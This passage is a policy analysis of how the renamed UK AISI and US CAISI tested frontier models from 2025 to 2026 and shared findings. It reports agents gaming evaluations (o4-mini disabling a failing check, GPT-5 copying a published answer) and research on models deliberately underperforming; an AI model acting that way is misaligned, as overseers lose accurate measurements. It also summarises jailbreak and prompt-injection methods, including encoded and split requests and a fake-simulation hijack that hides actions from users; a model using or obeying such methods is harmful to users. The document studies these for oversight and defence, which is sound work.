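Seven weeks later, in July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI more tasks, some of which extended the June list. CAISI was to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, publish the results "as appropriate", and help intelligence agencies gather and distribute information about foreign AI projects. It was also to work with developers to evaluate the national-security risks of frontier models, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed this part for recognising that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national-security risks.

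Other tasks were closer to the safety research that the new name seemed to exclude. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, would lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on three problems: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within limits even if it behaves badly), and robustness against attack. The White House justified the programme by saying that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes it risky to use in defence. Although the motive is military, developers without defence contracts could use the results equally well. CAISI would also help organise a hackathon in which academics tested AI systems for weaknesses.

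The White House also told CAISI to host meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers would "share learnings and best practices" on building evaluations. These meetings were for sharing testing methods rather than results, and the White House did not name developers among the participants. CAISI was to work more directly with developers by helping them protect their technology from hackers and insiders, which would spread knowledge about theft but not necessarily about safeguards that fail.

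Plans for handling AI incidents came closer to sharing safety lessons. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to give incident response teams standards and equipment for AI failures. *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, also notes provisions for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. These were recommendations, and Bullock points out that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

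Developers might also have become warier of CAISI. The law firm Steptoe notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but that its evaluations could prompt other bodies to do so, especially where they reveal risks that existing rules might cover. A company that shares this view has more reason to insist on confidentiality before it lets CAISI test a model.

### Continuity or narrowing

Kyle, who renamed the institute, said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. AISI's early priorities, which included weapons and cyber-attacks, are good evidence for their view.

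But Kyle went further in his statement to Parliament, saying the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the government's promise, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine in 2023, that the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. It also doesn't fit AISI's work, a small part of which dealt with bias, including a study of biased career advice published in February 2024.

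The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected mainly to the removal of bias from AISI's scope. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, as "deeply concerned" by the explicit cut. He feared that AISI would deal only with a far narrower set of risks, and noted that the *International AI Safety Report* treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms. Kyle relied on the same report for his warning about risks from models themselves, so he was keeping a possible future harm in scope while dropping one that already had victims. A defender could reply that a government testing body with limited staff should work on the worst outcomes and leave bias to others, who don't need classified knowledge to study it. That is reasonable as far as expertise goes, but it doesn't solve the problem of how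 those others would get access to unreleased models.

AI Now, another research organisation, worried less about which subjects AISI covered than about how strict its tests would be. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she warned that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could lead to such systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept apart from partnerships with industry. She had reason for concern, because the press release announcing AISI's new name also announced a government agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate unit handled that agreement, and AISI does not certify models. But the department that tests Anthropic's models now also hoped the company would help with economic growth, which might make officials reluctant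 to publicise a flaw.

In the United States, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation was relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He added that lawmakers now had to give it enough money and authority. Four months earlier, Carson had called the reported cuts at NIST a gift to China, so he was comparing the new name with the prospect of cuts. CAISI still tested models and had agreements with developers.

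In July, Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a deeper shift from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The new duties are the strongest support for his view, because opposing foreign regulation and measuring the competition with China were not part of the old mission. Carson was right that the testing continued, but its purpose had changed. This could affect lesson sharing, since the purpose of testing influences which findings officials spend time writing up for others.

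### Which failures the new remits cover

The claim that the remits narrowed is easier to judge for specific kinds of failure than in general, so the table sorts six kinds according to the official texts of 2025, including the Action Plan.

| Kind of failure | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a user gets dangerous help from a model | Kept, with more on crime | Kept, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
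| Hijacking: an attacker takes over an agent | Kept by implication | Kept |
| Deception: a model misleads its users or testers | Kept, but in general terms | Kept for adversaries' models, unclear for American ones |
| Loss of control: people cannot correct or stop a model | Kept, but in general terms | Unclear in June, with research on control added in July |
| Bias: a model treats groups of people unfairly | Dropped | Dropped as discrimination, with "ideological bias" in its place |
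| Harm to users: a model hurts the person using it | Unclear | Unclear |

Misuse and hijacking fared best under the new remits. The Commerce Department told CAISI to measure and improve the security of AI systems, which covers the hijacking tests the institute had released in January 2025. British ministers did not mention hijacking, but it is an attack on an AI system, so it fits even the narrow 2023 definition of AI security.

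It is harder to say where deception fits in the new remits, particularly the American one. According to WIRED, part of the institute's job under President Biden was to find out whether models could become deceptive and dangerous. In June 2025 the department asked CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. If a tester finds that a Chinese model reports a task as finished when it is not, the tester can write this up as possible covert behaviour. If an American model does the same, the tester would have to present it as a vulnerability or a demonstrable risk. This is possible, since the department also wanted CAISI to identify weaknesses in American systems, but the remit gives testers less reason to do so, even though American developers would benefit most from hearing about the problem.

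UK AISI continued to study deception and loss of control, so the fear that its work would narrow proved mostly wrong in those areas. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists AISI's research areas as including alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), control, and autonomy, which covers models that copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. AISI was still studying misbehaving agents in 2026. A remit confined to weapons and crime would have excluded much of this work.

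Both governments dropped unfair treatment of groups from their institutes' remits, and in the US the change went beyond CAISI. In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to check their systems. A developer that found its model rejecting job applicants by race would therefore have had less help from both NIST's guidance and CAISI's tests. In Britain, AISI had covered the subject in its career-advice study, but one study is too little to show that more would have followed.

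The 2025 remits are least clear about harm to users. The founding paper mentioned chatbots that encourage harmful actions, and AISI's original plans included psychological harm. The American strategy of 2024 covered public safety and individual rights. Neither government ruled these subjects out in 2025, but neither included them among its examples. AISI later listed research on how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, which partly covers these subjects. If an American developer's chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, CAISI's listed duties would not clearly include investigating the case or warning other companies whose chatbots might do the same.

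## Flaws reported privately to developers, mid-2025 to May 2026

The turn to security narrowed what the institutes looked for, but it could also have helped lesson sharing. A developer might trust a national-security body with more of its secrets and act faster on its findings. The institutes would then find more flaws, get more of them fixed, and have more to pass on. The best evidence comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in their products. Both companies had given the testers a lot of access and fixed flaws as a result, but they told other developers little about the repairs.

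### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025), early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand how it was built, and they later attacked the version released in July.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. According to OpenAI, CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CyberScoop attributes this early doubt to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account is probably more reliable. CAISI's staff then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack,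 which worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

So the first two of the four steps, finding the failure and telling the developer, went very well. The new remit can't be the only reason, because CAISI published its research on hijacking before the renaming.

OpenAI did part of the third step by describing the attack in general terms. Another company could learn that an ordinary software flaw may become dangerous when an attacker can also hijack the agent, so it shouldn't dismiss a flaw just because other defences seem to contain it. It could also have its software security staff and AI specialists test agents together, as CAISI did. But OpenAI did not describe the two flaws or the repairs, so others could not check their own agents for the same mistakes. The speed of the repair suggests that the mistakes were in particular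 pieces of OpenAI's code, in which case the details may not have helped a competitor much.

The public record does not show the fourth step, and neither CAISI nor OpenAI mentioned warning another maker of agents. CAISI's own announcement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published on 25 September, contains no technical findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI wrote that this kind of work was "raising the bar for the wider industry" and would help governments develop best practices, which is a slower and less certain way to reach a developer such as Google than contacting it directly.

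### Months of testing on safeguards

The institutes' work on safeguards lasted longer and involved more access. AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get harmful answers out of Claude. Anthropic described its work with the institutes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day as OpenAI's post.

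| | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | AISI | AISI and CAISI |
| Products | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Models provided | Versions with some protections removed | Versions from unprotected to fully protected |
| Inside information | Prototype safeguards, internal rules, written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Prototype safeguards, design details, known weaknesses, internal rules, live filter scores |
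| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact in critical phases |
| Flaws | More than a dozen detailed reports | Five examples, no total |
| Time to fix | Not stated | Not stated |

The inside information helped testers improve their attacks. Someone attacking a filter from outside learns only whether each attempt got through, while a tester who can see the filter's score also learns whether a small change in wording brought the attempt closer to success. Anthropic also gave testers access to a range of protected and unprotected models, so they could develop an attack against an unprotected one and then adapt it to stronger defences.

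In both projects, testers found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. OpenAI used AISI's jailbreaks as a test set for improving its monitoring. It responded to some of the reports by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by training its filters further. AISI also found badly chosen settings that let harmful material in or out unchecked, and OpenAI corrected them.

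By OpenAI's account, AISI believed that the whole system had become substantially stronger. Toward the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off so many warnings while developing one that a real attacker would probably have been banned. OpenAI had switched off its banning system for AISI, so some flaws would have been much harder for an outsider to find. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but AISI referred its readers to OpenAI's post, which it would be very unlikely to do if the post misrepresented its view.

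Anthropic described the attacks in more detail. Testers misled its filters with planted text, disguised requests in codes, and broke harmful material into pieces that looked harmless in a longer text. The split-request example at the start resembles this last attack. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking the single attack.

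### What another developer could use

Anthropic's post was probably the more useful of the two to a competitor. A safety team at Google could turn the list of attacks into tests for its own filters within a few days, and would learn that blocking one disguise at a time may not be enough. An explanation of the redesign would have been even more useful, but Anthropic didn't publish one, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or giving away commercially useful work.

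The companies were more open about how to work with government testers. Anthropic recommended giving testers deep access and testing repeatedly, because they find more complex flaws once they know a system well. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion. This is good advice for a developer about to sign its first agreement with CAISI, but it won't help one fix a filter. Anthropic also encouraged other companies to work with the institutes and to "share their own lessons more widely", which suggests they weren't already sharing freely.

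The institutes could also have passed a lesson from one company to another without revealing its source. AISI tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, and a tester who had beaten OpenAI's filter with one kind of disguise would naturally try it on Anthropic's. Anthropic would then receive a report about its own filter, with no mention of OpenAI. CAISI had already reused one of AISI's attacks in 2024, although on a newer version of the same company's model. Neither institute claimed to have moved attacks between companies, so this is only a plausible guess.

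In September 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a short post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which gave two purposes for this work, helping governments understand the risks and helping leading developers strengthen their systems. Passing a warning from one developer to another would fit the second purpose, but AISI did not mention it. Like CAISI, it left the details to the companies, so the company with the flaw could decide how much its competitors would learn.

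### A filter for nuclear-weapons questions

Classification should be an especially serious obstacle with nuclear weapons, since so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic got around part of the problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Together they built a filter for conversations about making such weapons, which Anthropic announced on 21 August 2025. Neither AISI nor CAISI was a partner, so the project is evidence about what classified expertise can produce, but little evidence about the institutes' change of direction.

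The work also began well before the institutes got their new names. Anthropic dates the partnership to April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that in October 2024 President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment, then listed signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

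NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the filter on invented conversations. NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, and NNSA checked the filter's labels. The filter caught 94.8% of the conversations about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks because the test included few harmless conversations. The three percentages imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, almost all conversations are harmless, so a 1%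 error rate would produce a great many false alarms.

When Anthropic ran the filter on a portion of Claude's traffic, the filter wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A further system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. Other developers could add a similar review before anyone acts on a warning.

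Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, and to make its resources available to other developers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It is less clear what those companies would have received, because Anthropic presented the project as a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". A competitor might have needed to ask the agency for the list of warning signs. The method is still a lesson in itself, since it shows that officials can write down the warning signs without revealing the secrets behind them, and that both sides can check the result with invented examples.

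The Frontier Model Forum published its first findings on the subject, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), five months later. It had held workshops during 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. Experts at the workshops warned that progress would be difficult without access to highly classified information, so the Forum studied the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear plants instead of weapons development. The paper mentioned filters as one possible safeguard, with links to Anthropic's work and to AISI's research on removing dangerous material from training data. It did not explain how to build Anthropic's filter or report that any Forum member had adopted it.

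Members of the Frontier Model Forum may have learned more in private. The Forum set up a group on AI and nuclear risks, and its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* lists shared protective measures among the group's aims. Members may also have had little interest in the filter. The Forum argued that an attacker's main difficulty is obtaining nuclear material, not knowledge, and that strengthening security at nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what models can do. A developer persuaded by this could decline to copy the filter for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

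A dispute over military uses of AI then put Anthropic and NNSA's joint work on preventing nuclear misuse in doubt. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. NNSA responded that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Another developer thinking of building a filter with NNSA could reasonably worry that the agency's help might end suddenly.

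### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. CAISI now had agreements with five competing developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

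Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a sensible way to find out what a model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards, since refusals would otherwise hide some of its abilities. But to find out how the safeguards fail, testers also need the finished safeguards, which Anthropic provided in 2025.

The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. They did not make every test classified, but someone would have to rewrite the lessons from classified tests for engineers without clearance. NNSA had done something similar for Anthropic after a year of testing. CAISI did not mention doing this for other companies in its announcement.

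Officials from other agencies could take part in the evaluations and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Their feedback could help a developer, because a specialist in biological weapons might notice a dangerous answer that a software tester would miss. NIST did not specify whether the feedback went to developers or only to CAISI. If it went only to CAISI, staff there would have had to decide what they could pass on.

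NIST wrote that the agreements "support information-sharing" and said they were meant to bring about voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. This most naturally means sharing between each developer and the government. For example, CAISI would tell Google about a weakness in Google's model, and Google would tell CAISI what its model could do. "Product improvements" could be stretched to include warning Google about a weakness in OpenAI's model, but NIST didn't say so, and it announced no rules on what CAISI could repeat. Developers would have cared about having their models' flaws shared with competitors, so NIST would probably have mentioned such sharing if the agreements had included it.

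Microsoft came closest to promising lesson sharing. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it promised to "share what we learn" and look for ways to apply it to AI testing more broadly. It planned to work with NIST on shared datasets and procedures for finding unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. If NIST later published these, any developer could test its own models with them. But Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the datasets and procedures were for testing Microsoft's models, so "shared" may only have meant between Microsoft and the government.

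Microsoft also signed an agreement with AISI that included research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. British ministers had not listed harm to users among AISI's priorities in 2025, but AISI evidently still took up the subject under its new remit.

### Whether the security mandate won the access

The companies' explanations support the case for a security mandate. Anthropic valued governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threats, and Microsoft wrote that the institutes and the agencies they work with had expertise no one else could offer. The timing also fits, since AISI began its detailed work on OpenAI's biological safeguards three months after it was renamed, and OpenAI and CAISI worked together on agent security the month after CAISI was renamed.

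But familiarity could have produced the same result. Anthropic described a relationship that started with consultations and grew into continuous testing, as one would expect if the testers had proved useful and discreet. Both institutes also had security expertise under their old names. The best evidence for the security explanation would be a developer that refused an institute some kind of access before the name change and granted it afterward. Neither company described such a reversal.

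Fear of more capable models explains the agreements of May 2026 even better. Insurance Journal links them to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering closer oversight, possibly including approving new models before release. A developer that expected compulsory checks had a good reason to accept voluntary ones first, whatever the testing body was called.

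Security concerns can also reduce an institute's access to models, especially if the institute is foreign. In September 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing and limited its use to selected US organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI could still find flaws when it received the model later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

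## Public evaluation reports and joint tests, mid-2025 to May 2026

A published report reaches every developer, including those that have no agreement with either institute, while a private report helps only one. Its usefulness depends on whether it describes only a symptom, such as a successful attack on a model, or also explains the cause or offers a fix. In the first year under their new mandates, the institutes published symptoms, causes and fixes, but seldom all three for the same failure. CAISI reported how often Chinese models failed, and was more helpful about how its own tests had failed. AISI explained why some safeguards are weak but did not name the models.

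### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation followed from the AI Action Plan and compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

In the hijacking test, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

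CAISI's announcement did not explain why the attacks on DeepSeek's models worked so easily or how to strengthen the models, so an American developer learned mainly that its own models did better. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a developer could repeat the attacks and look for the cause, which it couldn't do with a competitor's closed model.

The comparison may not have been quite fair. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models on local machines instead of through the developers' online services. That can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the others for download. CAISI was therefore partly comparing downloaded models with commercial services, whose owners can add filters. A separate result for gpt-oss would be the best check, but CAISI's announcement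 combines the American models in one figure. TechRepublic gives a range of 5 to 12% for American models and 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's. If gpt-oss was in the American range, DeepSeek's weakness had little to do with missing filters.

The framing is easier to criticise. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated the "adversary" label. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as American ones. A test built around one party's narratives can't show whether American models have political slants too. Several of the headline findings were about price and popularity, which may interest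 buyers but don't help anyone repair a safeguard. For example, one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, did similar work for 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models were even less useful for this purpose, because they contained no hijacking or jailbreak results.

| | DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 |
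|---|---|---|---|
| American models compared | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| Hijacking and jailbreaks | Both tested | No results | No results |
| Censorship | Four times as many party narratives as American models | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English | No results |
| Cost | American model 35% cheaper on average | No results | DeepSeek cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
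| Ability | Behind the best American models | Modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | About 8 months behind |

Limited time or staff seems the more likely reason for the missing security tests. A narrower remit can't be the reason, since hijacking and misuse were at the centre of CAISI's new duties. CAISI brought back both kinds of test for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

CAISI put a lot of work into ranking models in its evaluation of V4 Pro. It borrowed a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. On the published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving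 a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But some of the tasks were private, so the result is hard for DeepSeek to check, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only part of the test. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the closest American model, which counts in its favour because the finding did not fit the Commerce Secretary's earlier claims.

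### Whether American failures got less detail

CAISI was more open about weak safeguards in Chinese models than in American ones. In the same month, it published DeepSeek's jailbreak rate but left OpenAI to describe the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had already fixed those flaws, so the risk of helping attackers was a weaker reason than usual for CAISI to stay silent. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI is a likelier reason, since it had no such relationship to protect with DeepSeek.

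Other developers may still have learned more from the American companies' failures than from DeepSeek's. OpenAI's account of the attack on ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's list of disguises were both more specific than anything in CAISI's announcement about DeepSeek. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic could choose what to reveal.

CAISI also named American models in some of its own publications. In a January 2025 post on agent hijacking, NIST identified the model behind the tested agents as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2025, CAISI named several American models that had cheated in its tests and showed how they did it.

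### Agents that cheat in tests

NIST published this work as a post by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI. They defined cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the task should measure and how the tester built it, so that the score no longer reflects the skill. Their tool used language models to search old test transcripts for cheating, and people then checked the cases of successful cheating. The tool found successful cheating in 0.3% of the transcripts from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in 4.8% of those from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a known software flaw. These rates are minimums, because the tool may have missed some cases.

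CAISI illustrated the problem with extracts from the transcripts:

- GPT-5 found a published solution to a hacking puzzle online and copied the answer.
- OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it disabled the check.
- GPT-4o was supposed to freeze a server by exploiting a particular flaw, and it flooded the server with random data instead.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one hacking puzzle, and none succeeded.

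CAISI was partly at fault. It had allowed internet access in a coding test so that agents could install software, and learned only from transcripts published by other evaluators that those evaluators ran the same test offline. It had also left the answer to one puzzle in a file the agents could read, and its instructions for the Cybench puzzles did not forbid looking up solutions online.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes its fixes. CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in cybersecurity tests to software installation and approved sites. It published old and new versions of its instructions, including a new rule that crashing a server without using the specified flaw counts as failure. It also advised other evaluators to have several models review each transcript, and to give those models the intended solution and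 examples of cheating.

This post describes a symptom, its cause and a fix, which makes it the most complete lesson CAISI published in the period. A developer could apply most of it to its own tests within a week or two. CAISI repaired the tests but did not explain how to train a model that won't cheat. Developers might still benefit from looking for these loopholes in training, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both described coding agents that learned to pass tests without doing the work.

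CAISI may have been able to name the models because it blamed the tests. OpenAI did not have to admit that a safeguard had failed, and the models were already public. This would also explain why the post is much more detailed than CAISI's announcement about ChatGPT Agent.

The findings also raise a small doubt about the reports on Chinese models. Opus 4 was one of the models CAISI listed as having cheated on CVE-Bench. Two weeks later, CAISI gave Opus 4 a score of 66.7% on that benchmark, compared with 50.5% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and did not mention any correction for cheating. A correction might have reduced the gap, but it probably would not have changed the overall result, because GPT-5, which was not on the list, scored almost as well as Opus 4.

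### Common methods and a network without "safety"

Hamin and Edelman wanted the people who design and run tests to agree on basic rules, such as when an agent may use the internet. CAISI sought similar agreements with other governments. According to NIST, CAISI hosted the international network of institutes in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to discuss good practice and open questions in automated evaluations. People from industry took part, so at least some developers heard the discussion.

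At about the same time, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Both founding institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the old title no longer suited them. The members chose a name that describes a group comparing methods, rather than replacing "safety" with "security".

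UK AISI lists ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. That focus is probably easier for them to agree on because they regulate AI in very different ways. Japanese and American officials, for example, can agree on how many times to repeat a test without discussing whose model failed it.

NIST described the result of the San Diego meeting as a preliminary consensus that reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft *Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, then open for public comment. Such guidance can fix a bad test, but it does not spread knowledge of a failure found in a particular model. It helps lesson sharing indirectly, because it is easier to see whether two developers' agents have the same weakness if both are tested under the same conditions.

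### What AISI could say without names

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that same month. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute had previously shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. The report was meant for a wider audience, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it an accessible summary that would "cut through hype and misinformation".

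The AI Security Institute pooled its results, which let it make claims about the whole industry that no single developer could make. It had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It also compared two models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to get past the first model's safeguards, but more than seven hours and a new method to get past the second's.

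AISI also found that a model's resistance to attack depended most on how much effort the developer had put into its defences. It found almost no connection between resistance and capability, though it had expected that more capable models might resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Some developers had built filters for one subject and left others exposed. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that a jailbreak took five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI added that a filter can fail if the user and the model converse in a language or code that the filter can't interpret.

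A developer could act on these points by checking whether its biology filter also covers cyber-attacks and works in every language the model can use. AISI named companies when it described defences that had helped, such as OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's filters, but not when it described failures.

AISI said it kept models anonymous because it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. It probably also did so because it relied on developers' goodwill. But anonymity meant that competitors could not tell which model had taken seven hours to break, so they could not study what its developer had done differently. Customers could not identify and avoid the recent systems that, according to AISI, could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Most of AISI's capability charts showed the best score achieved so far, so readers could not follow one model from test to test,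 as the colour names used in May 2024 had allowed.

Anonymity mattered less where no developer's safeguard was at fault, as in AISI's work on models that deliberately do badly on tests, because developers can use the results without knowing which models were tested. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs of this behaviour and found none in which a model openly reasoned about it. It also tested ways to detect the behaviour in models that researchers had asked to do badly. In small models, a detector that reads the model's internal activity worked on both easy and hard tasks, while one that reads only the model's output got worse as the tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

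### Named models and hidden attacks

AISI and CAISI both contributed to a study that did name models, based on a public competition to hijack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with help from AISI and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

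Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic staff co-wrote the paper and their companies' models did well, so the results call for some caution. But participants did not know which model they were attacking. Amazon also helped design the scenarios, and its models were among the easier to hijack with attacks that had worked elsewhere.

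The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The study's evidence of weaknesses shared across models is more valuable. One type of attack was to tell the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the shared weaknesses come from how all these models learn to follow instructions. They recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions, but the study did not test these defences.

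CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises the study but omits the results for individual models. It is hard to see what the omission protected, as CAISI staff had helped write the paper that contained those results.

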